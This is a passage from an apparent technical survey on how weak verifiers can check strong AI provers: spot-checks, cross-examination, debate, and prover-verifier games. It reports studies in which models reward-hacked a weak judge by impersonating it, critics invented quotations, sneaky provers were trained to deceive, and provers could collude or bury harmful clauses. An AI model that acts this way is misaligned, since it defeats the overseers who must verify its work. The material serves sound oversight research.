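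### When the oracle is a polynomial

If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the procedure doesn't have to be robust and the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question. The prover finds one polynomial *G* that passes through all the questions and another, *F*, that passes through all the answers. It commits to both and gives a short argument that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random number *u*, has the prover reveal *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and asks the oracle whether *F*(*u*) is the right answer to *G*(*u*).

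Suppose an oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the procedure asks it about 3 and then 5. The polynomial *G*(*z*) = 2*z* + 1 gives 3 at *z* = 1 and 5 at *z* = 2, so *F*(*z*) = (2*z* + 1)² gives the true answers, 9 and 25. A prover that wants the second answer to be 26 can commit to 4*z*² + 5*z*, which gives 9 and 26. If the verifier picks *u* = 7, then *G*(7) = 15, and the oracle's answer is 225, or 23 modulo 101. The false polynomial gives 231, or 29 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects. A false polynomial of degree 2 can agree with the true one at no more than two of the 101 points. The real protocol uses an enormous range of numbers, so the chance of agreement is negligible, although soundness still depends on cryptography.

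This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. The cheat there relied on two oracles that differ in a single answer, but Barbara and colleagues note that different low-degree polynomials differ at many points.

The oracle is hard to provide because it must answer a question that nobody would naturally ask. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but computing its value at a random point takes practically every entry, as the four passages showed. Someone with the whole database would have to compute the value, and the verifier would have to trust the result. A search engine's operator could in principle offer this service for a fixed copy of the web, but a lawyer could not offer it for their own judgement. When a claim rests on human judgement, the verifier therefore has to rely on robustness.

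### The clause that decides everything

Real contracts often aren't robust. In Chen and colleagues' example, a single bad passage makes the contract unacceptable. Suppose one clause allows the supplier to sell students' exam records, and the strong agent lies about that clause but reports the other 9,999 judgements truthfully. The verifier's 459 random checks would miss the lie more than 95% of the time. To find it with 99% probability, the verifier would have to check 9,900 entries, as in the parity example.

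Chen and colleagues reply that people make mistakes anyway, so an output that a few wrong answers can overturn means little. They suggest using redundancy to restore robustness, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Having several lawyers judge each passage protects against occasional lapses, but it helps much less against a prover that can concentrate its lies on one passage. Suppose five lawyers judge each passage. The list then has 50,000 entries, and the prover needs to falsify only three of them to reverse the majority on the clause about exam records. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the three, the verifier must check about 39,200 entries, roughly four times as many as before. Robustness depends on what share of the answers can be wrong without changing the verdict, and repeating every question equally doesn't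 increase that share.

Repeating only the decisive question increases the share of entries a cheat must falsify. If the list has one judgement on each of the other 9,999 passages and 205 on this clause, a cheat has to falsify 103 entries, just over 1% of the total. But the verifier must know beforehand which clause is decisive, and if it does, it can ask the lawyer about that clause directly.

A sensible review would therefore have the lawyer read every clause that could do serious harm on its own, such as those on liability and data, and spot-check the rest. This works if harmful terms are where lawyers expect them, but a strong agent that drafts the contract could hide one in a definition on page 90.

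No general method can make every procedure robust by asking the same oracle more questions. If such a method could make any procedure tolerate 1% wrong answers, the verifier could use the cryptographic protocol to check the result with a few hundred questions, however many the original procedure asked. The theorem of Barbara and colleagues rules out checking every procedure with so few questions. Redundancy can work only for tasks with helpful structure, and Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks have it.

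Robustness is most plausible for claims about averages and majorities, such as that most students would find a timetable reasonable or that most sources on the web give the same date for an event. Auditors and pollsters already check claims like these by sampling. The protocols usefully extend sampling to long computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. They don't help much with rare, decisive flaws, which a weak agent has most reason to fear.

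They also require a description of the procedure, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. For this reason, Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem. Someone must write the 10,000 questions about the contract. If the university leaves this to the strong agent, the agent can omit the question about selling exam records. The university would then sign a bad contract even though every answer the verifier checked was true.

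## Two provers that check each other

Random checks would probably miss one harmful clause among 10,000, but a second strong agent might point it out. Computer scientists have studied two ways of using a second prover. In a multi-prover proof, the provers cannot communicate while the verifier questions them, and the verifier compares their answers. In a debate, the provers hear each other and argue for opposite conclusions.

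### Questioning provers separately

Suppose 200 pairs among 40 exams have a student in common, and two agents claim that a valid timetable exists. They may agree on any strategy beforehand. In each round, the verifier tosses a coin:

- On heads, it picks an exam at random and asks both agents for its slot. The answers must match.
- On tails, it picks one of the 200 pairs at random and asks each agent about one of the two exams. The answers must differ.

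If no valid timetable exists, the agents risk being caught whatever strategy they use. When both answer from the same timetable, that timetable has a clash in at least one of the 200 pairs, so the verifier catches them with probability at least 1/400 per round. When their timetables differ on some exam, the probability is at least 1/80. After 2,000 rounds, a false claim goes undetected with probability below 1%. A single prover would pass every round, because it would hear both questions before it answered.

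With 40 exams, sending the timetable would be simpler. Cross-examination is useful when the solution is too long to send. If the solution is also encoded in a way that spreads errors, as in probabilistically checkable proofs, a verifier can check any claim in the class NEXP. These are claims that a solution exists, even if writing it down would take exponentially long. With one prover, the verifier can check only claims in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a smaller class.

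As Hammond and Adam-Day explain, the provers may coordinate before the questioning but not during it. If they can exchange messages in secret, they act as one prover, and the verifier loses the extra power it gained from having two. Carlson's suggestion of questioning several provers depends on the same isolation, which is hard to guarantee for agents that need network access to do their work.

### Following one disputed branch

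In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the university's contract has ten parts, each with ten sections of ten clauses, and ten passages in each clause. One strong agent, the defender, says that every passage is acceptable. Another, the critic, disagrees. The debate could go as follows:

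1. The defender splits its claim into ten, one for each part. The critic disputes part 7.
2. The defender splits part 7 into ten sections. The critic disputes section 3.
3. They continue to a single clause and then to a single passage, which allows the supplier to sell students' exam records.
4. The lawyer reads the passage and rejects it, so the critic wins.

If every passage is acceptable, any path the critic takes ends in a passage the lawyer approves, and the defender wins. If one passage is unacceptable, a critic that knows where it is can always lead the debate there. The lawyer reads one passage instead of thousands. Some passages may be harmful only in combination, so the defender's list must include claims about combinations, and the verifier must be able to tell whether the list is complete.

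Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debates between two perfect players can settle exactly the claims in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Chen and colleagues note that this result, unlike Shamir's theorem for a single prover, relativizes, meaning that it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same outside source of answers. It therefore covers claims that rest on a lawyer's judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate it must inspect, and finds that very few are enough even for complex tasks.

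### Debaters with limited computing power

A perfect critic can find any flaw because it has unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras therefore developed doubly efficient debate, in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation.

Suppose the university has a written procedure that asks the lawyer 10,000 questions and combines the answers. The defender writes out a full run of the procedure, with the answers it expects the lawyer to give. The critic runs the same procedure and points to the first step it thinks is wrong. The verifier checks only that step, which may require asking the lawyer one question. A dishonest defender gains nothing from extra computing power, because one wrong step is enough to lose. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, a fixed number of questions to the human judge is enough for any feasible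 computation, under suitable assumptions.

However, the honest side must be able to carry out the whole procedure. If a claim has 99 sub-claims, each of those has 99 more, and so on for ten levels, the bottom level has about 9 × 10¹⁹ statements, which is more than any agent can examine.

### Obfuscated arguments

When the critic can't examine everything, it may know a claim is false but be unable to say where the argument for it fails. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

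For example, let *N* be the product of two 300-digit primes. The defender claims that *N* is prime because no whole number from 2 to 10³⁰⁰ divides it. It splits this range into ten smaller ones and claims that none contains a divisor. The critic can quickly find out that *N* is not prime by using a standard random test, so it knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But it can't tell which one without factoring *N*, which is impractical at this size. It has to guess, and after about 300 rounds it almost certainly arrives at a number that does not divide *N*. The defender then wins with a false claim, although it doesn't know the factors either.

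Here the critic could win by showing the judge the result of the random test, if the rules allowed it. Many arguments in ordinary language cannot be refuted with such a test.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy, summarised in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. The critic becomes an estimator and gives each sub-claim a probability instead of naming a false one. The prover must then challenge the estimates. In the example, the estimator can rate each range as probably containing no divisor and still maintain that *N* is not prime. A prover that cannot find the factors cannot show which estimate is wrong.

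This protocol assumes stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. An argument about 10³⁰⁰ possible divisors fails this condition badly. Without stability, the protocol still discourages dishonesty, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a true claim. For instance, if *N* really were prime, the prover would need a better argument than the list of ranges. The protocol therefore needs this assumption to be useful, not to be safe, although a weak agent that has to reject most true claims gains little from the protocol.

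### Picking a sub-claim at random

Prover-estimator debate has two other weaknesses. It guarantees honesty only on average over many claims, and the estimator's winning strategy can depend on the prover's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which honesty is each side's best strategy on every claim, whatever the other side does. The critic can either object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a sub-claim at random and continue the debate there.

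Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the defender says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If the defender says only 50 do, one lie could be enough to change the result, so the critic can object and the defender loses.

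If the debate has three such levels, the critic has at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a false statement. Repeating the debate 293 times raises the critic's chance of catching the defender to 99%. The judge evaluates at most 293 of the 970,299 statements at the bottom of the tree. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as an oracle can do much better. If the critic's best guaranteed chance is exactly one in four at each level, any such method needs at least 63 judgements to be right 99% of the time.

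The contract with the clause about exam records is a much harder case. One bad passage decides the outcome, and a critic picking at random has a one in ten chance of choosing the part that contains it at each of four levels. The overall chance of finding it is one in 10,000, no better than picking a passage at random from the whole contract. Debate saves the lawyer's time here only if the critic can recognise the harmful clause.

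### Does the truthful side have an advantage?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI models with equal computational abilities, one of them truthful. Rewarding each side for winning gives the critic a reason to expose lies, but also a reason to attack true claims. The cross-check can fail if the two provers have the same blind spots, which shared training may cause, or if they agree not to expose each other.

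Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support, since models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already believed. But in direct comparisons, their arguments for positions they did not believe tended to be rated higher in quality.

An honest debater may also lose to better rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model argued that the culprit was guilty and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies, or by making them longer. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten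 side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so rhetorical tricks in general may have a smaller effect than the study found. But a debater trained to win would also keep the tricks that work.

Even a truthful argument can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate may verify the right claim while its framing influences how the judge interprets the evidence or makes later decisions. For instance, a defender could prove that one clause is harmless in a way that makes the lawyer less suspicious of the next.

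### Debates before weaker judges

Researchers measure what the second side contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. That same year, Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found that judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help. Some of the benefit in Khan's experiments therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence, which a judge with the full text would not need.

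Carro and colleagues measured accuracy before and after debates of three turns per side, with at most 100 words per turn. The AI judges in this comparison had received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-experts | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
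| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for the human judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The people who read debates had started well below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The benefit of debate itself may therefore be closer to 8 points than to 16. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

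Letting judges discuss their verdicts was riskier. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. The debating model played both roles: as proposer it gave its own answer, and as critic it could agree or disagree with that answer. They scored the judges' verdicts with a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

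Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. A pair of Qwen models gained 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no significant change. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion. For one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% under debate.

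The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but it suggests a practical check. Before relying on a critic, a weak agent can first test whether the critic is right more often than the agent alone on problems with known answers.

### Training debaters against a weak judge

A judge that performs well on ordinary arguments may fail once a model has trained to convince it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with mathematics questions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts determine the model's reward. The judge was weaker than the model, did not change during training,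 and did not know the correct answers.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the true answers. That gain is small, but accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

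The critic still did not become honest. It was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, and although some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so by late in training. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost all problems by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy with this weaker judge but made no difference with the stronger one.

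### When one debater is much stronger

The two sides don't always need equal ability. In doubly efficient debate, the honest side only needs to be able to carry out the agreed procedure. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic needs to understand how the sub-claims combine but doesn't need to know which are false. For a simple majority vote, the scheduling agent could therefore pick the papers at random itself, without a second strong agent.

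Where the critic does have to find the flaw, a large gap in ability is dangerous. A much stronger defender could word the sale of exam records so that the critic does not recognise it as harmful. The critic would then dispute some other passage, the lawyer would approve that passage, and the bad contract would pass. A much stronger critic is less of a threat to an honest defender, as long as the debate follows a tree and the lawyer judges the last passage correctly. In a free exchange of arguments, a stronger critic might persuade the lawyer to reject a sound contract.

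Experiments provide little evidence about large gaps in ability, because Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues had the same model play both sides, as did Kenton and colleagues in their main runs. In the training study, the researchers paired solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Early in training, solvers and critics with more training won more often against the same opponent, but these comparisons didn't measure whether the judge was right. In preliminary runs with critics that did not train alongside the solver, debate did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

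## Training a strong prover and a weak verifier together

In the debate-training experiments, the judge did not learn, so a solver that found a weakness could keep exploiting it. Developers can instead train the verifier along with the prover. This is most useful when nobody can write a fixed checker by hand, for example to judge whether a program does what a plain-English request asks. But people cannot prove a learned verifier sound by analysing its instructions, the way they can with the fixed checkers that self-proving models face.

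### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game for training two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, on yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for the right answer. The prover earns a reward when the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. If the true answer is "yes", both gain when the prover sends evidence the verifier can check. If it is "no", the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier, and the verifier learns what evidence not to trust.

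An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. Ideally, every equilibrium would be a complete and sound proof system. Whether this holds depends on which side chooses its strategy first.

Suppose the question is whether a list of exams has a valid timetable, and half of the lists do. If the verifier commits first, its best strategy is to say "yes" only when it receives a timetable without clashes. The prover then does best by sending a valid timetable whenever one exists, and it cannot convince the verifier otherwise. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits first, every equilibrium is a complete and sound proof system, as long as the verifier has some strategy that never errs with an honest prover and never accepts a false claim. A verifier with a worse strategy could switch to that one, and the prover would respond with correct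 proofs.

If the prover commits first, it does best by saying nothing useful. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the verifier's probability for "yes". Suppose the prover sends real timetables whenever they exist, and the verifier learns to assign "yes" 99% for true claims and 1% for false ones. The average penalty is (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If the prover sends the same meaningless message every time, the verifier can only answer 50%, and the penalty falls to 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people no longer know what is true.

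If both sides choose at the same time, a sound proof system is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores it, because neither can improve that outcome alone. The verifier must also choose its strategy before it sees the particular exam list. Otherwise, in the mathematical model, it can pick "always say yes" for a list that has a timetable and "always say no" for one that doesn't, without checking anything.

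One experiment used images of 10 × 10 coloured squares. The verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign but could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for a location. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location that looked most like one.

The verifier could have reached high accuracy during training without checking these locations, by learning to recognise a pattern in the prover's messages that marked false claims. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. In a harder test, they adjusted the messages directly to try to make the verifier output "yes". The verifier rejected all false claims in the first test and about 99% in the second. Another verifier, trained with a prover whose goal was always the right answer, accepted every false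 claim in both tests.

### What checkable solutions cost

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models, using school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

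The researchers then trained a prover against a much smaller verifier. In their main example, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The prover was a single model that played a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original model and earlier provers, then trained a new prover against that verifier.

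Over the rounds of training, the sneaky prover took longer to find convincing wrong solutions, and its errors became subtler. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human judgements. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

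The results suggest that a small model can partly stand in for a human reader during training. However, the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and note that their method may exaggerate it, because the model reasoned in the same text that it had to make easy to check.

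The capability gap also affected training. When the verifier was ten times smaller still, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work, while a prover can easily imitate the mistakes of a verifier its own size, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings.

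A reward that put correctness ahead of being convincing also worked badly. Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee use separate models to find an answer and to explain it. They train the solver only to be correct and then leave it unchanged. The translator rewrites the solver's work so that a weaker verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

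They prove that when the verifier commits first, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold: the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every faithful translation whose answer is correct, and it rejects every solution whose answer is wrong. The solver can therefore be wrong about some problems. Kirchner and colleagues had included correctness in their definition of checkability, so a prover that failed on one problem could not count as checkable.

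The proof assumes that some available verifier can classify every solution correctly. A weak agent may be unable to learn to do this, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. Their own version of the 2024 method reached only 22.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates their method's advantage, because they changed several details of the older one. They also acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have been a major cause of its low score.

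They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their published samples gives reason to doubt it. The problem asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 126 books for the second day, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator showed the same two steps but answered 126. A verifier has to do the addition itself to tell which answer is right. That is easy here, but in a longer proof the missing step might be one that a weak agent can't do.

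The translator's reasons may also differ from the solver's, because "faithful" refers only to the final answer. The scheduling agent could still use a good translation to check an answer, but not to learn how the strong agent reached it.

### Neural interactive proofs

In these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides without asking questions. Interactive proofs can go beyond short certificates because the verifier can ask questions, so Hammond and Adam-Day define a more general messaging game. Its rules set up channels and determine who may write in each one at each moment. Agents see only the channels they belong to, and the game ends when the verifier announces its decision. A debate can take place in one shared channel, while in cross-examination each prover has a private channel with the verifier. The rules leave the content of the messages for the networks to learn.

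Hammond and Adam-Day also show that the theorem about the single-message game depends on a verifier that never accepts a false claim, which limits the game to problems in NP. If the verifier may toss coins and sometimes err, the correspondence between equilibria and valid proofs no longer holds. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof valid if the verifier's greatest chance of rejecting a true claim and its greatest chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1, so that it is more likely to accept any true claim than any false one.

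Their counterexample has four inputs, 0 to 3, and the claim is that the input is odd. In one part of the example, the verifier always accepts the message 1, accepts 2 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts 3. An honest prover sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. This is a valid proof, because the verifier accepts every odd input, and none of the prover's three possible strategies gets an even input accepted more than 5/8 of the time. But it is not an equilibrium, since the prover gains by sending 2 when the input is 2.

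The other part is meant to show an equilibrium that is not a valid proof, but contains a mistake. In the supposed equilibrium, the prover sends 3 for input 3. The prover would switch to another permitted strategy that differs only in sending 1 for input 3, because the verifier always accepts 1.

The conclusion is still correct, as a simpler case shows. Suppose a verifier judges claims that programs are correct. Half of the claims are true, and 10% of both the true and the false ones concern unusual programs. Against the most convincing proofs available, the verifier has two methods:

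- Method A accepts every true claim and accepts each false claim with probability 1/2.
- Method B is always right about ordinary programs and always wrong about unusual ones.

Method A alone is a valid proof. But in the single-message game, the verifier's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the right verdict, and using B with probability 7/11 (about 64%) maximizes that score. For unusual programs, the verifier then accepts true claims 36% of the time and false ones 82% of the time. It can therefore perform well on average while failing completely on rare programs, which a dishonest prover would look for.

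Hammond and Adam-Day fix this by changing the score and allowing many rounds of questions. The verifier minimises the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false ones. In the example, it would use only method A. They prove that, when the verifier commits first, the valid proofs are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game, although finding such an equilibrium is hard.

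They compare seven protocols by what a verifier could check with ideal players:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Claims it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message game | 1 | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | One message, then a verdict | MA |
| Debate | 2 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2 | Many rounds | NEXP |
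| Zero-knowledge version, one prover | 1 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Zero-knowledge version, two provers | 2 | Many rounds | NEXP |

The complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur) resembles NP, except that the verifier may use randomness when checking the certificate and has a small chance of error. In the Merlin-Arthur classifier, the message comes from either a helpful or an unhelpful prover, and the verifier isn't told which. The zero-knowledge versions add two networks to the training. One is trained to extract extra information from the prover, and the other is trained to imitate the resulting conversation without the prover's help.

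### Graphs and faulty programs

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested four of the protocols on 10,000 pairs of small graphs, with 7 to 11 points each. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from their labels. Its network was smaller than the prover's, which limited what it could work out alone. The verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly in the neural interactive proof with one prover. The single-message game, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement.

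This task favours a verifier that can question one prover. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other, which the prover can reliably give only if the graphs match. In the single-message game, the verifier can't ask questions. With two provers, it could in principle use the same method, but this seems to have been harder to learn.

The second experiment was closer to the scheduling agent's problem. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to judge whether a Python program met a request in ordinary language, and the stronger GPT-4o was the prover. The data covered 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct program and one in which GPT-4o-mini had planted a subtle bug. The typical bug changed only seven characters. The researchers trained both models over eight rounds on the conversations that had earned them rewards.

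Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained to work alone. The neural interactive proofs with one and two provers improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. The researchers also questioned each verifier ten times about every test program and counted the programs it got wrong all ten times. Most protocols clearly reduced this number, and the two-prover version reduced it the most.

The 11% gain is partly due to a weak baseline. With this training method, the verifier that worked alone learned to reject too many programs. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose substantially, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. Talking to a prover therefore probably helped less than the first comparison suggested. The verifier in debate had also rejected too many programs, perhaps because one debater only had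 to point to a single bug while the other had to defend the whole program. After the change, there were far fewer programs that it always got wrong.

### Provers that the verifier has never met

The main weakness of all these methods is that developers can measure a learned verifier's soundness only against the provers they have. Suppose a sneaky prover submits 1,000 false proofs and the verifier rejects them all. On similar problems, the same prover would probably fool the verifier less than 0.3% of the time, but a different prover may use a trick that works every time. The error bound for sum-check, by contrast, covers every possible prover.

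Kirchner and colleagues restrict their definition of soundness to provers from the same model family. They tested it by training new sneaky provers against finished verifiers. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth round. These tests show that attacks became harder, but a stronger attacker, or one trained for longer, could still succeed. Kirchner and colleagues describe their set of attacks as far from complete.

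One reply is to train for the worst case directly. Hammond and Adam-Day propose adding an adversary that picks the true and false claims on which the verifier does worst. They prove that this game has the same equilibria as their original one, provided the adversary can choose any claim. In practice, the adversary would have to find the verifier's worst mistakes among a vast number of programs, and someone would need to know the right verdict for each.

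Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that ordinary training on average cases can be enough if the problem is sufficiently regular, for instance if a small change in the input never changes the verifier's error much. Code fits this condition poorly, because a seven-character change can make a correct program faulty, and if the verifier doesn't notice, its verdict goes from right to wrong. They acknowledge that their experiments did not use some of their more advanced training methods, so there is still little evidence that worst-case training works on realistic tasks.

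Worst-case training is still worthwhile because it finds and removes weaknesses that average scores don't show. But it finds only the weaknesses that the available adversary can exploit. A strong agent far more capable than any model used in training may discover others, and the scheduling agent would have no warning. The training also produces a prover that is good at deception. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such a model could learn to manipulate both people and other AI systems.

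These experiments also all relied on training problems with known answers. The university could train the scheduling agent on short exam lists, which ordinary software can solve correctly, and then use it on lists of thousands of exams. But its checking skills may or may not carry over, and the university would have few known answers to test it against on the lists where it needs a strong agent's help.

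## When the verifier makes mistakes

In an interactive proof, the verifier carries out every check exactly as prescribed, but a scheduling agent built on a language model will sometimes misread a time or skip a line, as a person would. It may miss an error in a false claim or report an error in a true one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what such a verifier can still establish. The paper is about human verifiers, but its mathematics applies to any verifier whose error rate has a known limit.

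### Adding up evidence from imperfect checks

Three numbers describe each check:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the verifier performs the check correctly, whatever the prover does.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the verifier performs the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest prover gives an adequate answer.

At worst, every mistake by the verifier lets a false claim through. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most

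*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If a correct check catches a false claim half the time and the verifier is right 98% of the time, *r* is 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51.

The verifier keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*r*, which is about 1.96 here, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. To accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, the verifier accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Four passed checks bring the score to 14.8 and a fifth brings it to 29, so the verifier accepts after five.

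The rule works like a bet at fair odds. When the claim is false, the verifier has at most a 51% chance of multiplying its score by 1/0.51, and otherwise its score drops to zero. The score therefore cannot grow on average, and because it starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds against any prover, including one that adapts each answer to the conversation so far, so the rounds do not have to be independent.

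A true claim has to survive every round, so the verifier accepts it with probability at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds. If *a* is 99% and *c* is 98% in each of five rounds, that probability is at least about 86%.

The number *c* is the hardest of the three to justify because it must hold after every possible conversation. A strong agent might answer accurately but present its answers in a way that makes the verifier more likely to make mistakes. An average success rate on past checks therefore does not establish *c*, though it is usually the best evidence available for a trained verifier.

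Some methods work without a guaranteed bound. *E-valuator* (2025) and *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) compute similar running scores from the outputs of any automatic verifier. As Zhang and colleagues point out, both need labelled or reference data to interpret those outputs, so their guarantees depend on how closely the data resemble the cases the verifier will be used on.

### When more checking makes things worse

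Suppose 200 pairs of exams have a student in common, and the strong agent's timetable puts exactly one of these pairs in the same slot. Checking one pair at random has a 1/200 chance of finding the clash. A verifier that never errs needs 598 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, because 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is just under 0.05. Checking each of the 200 pairs once would find the clash for certain with about a third as many checks. Random checking takes more because it often repeats pairs the verifier has already checked.

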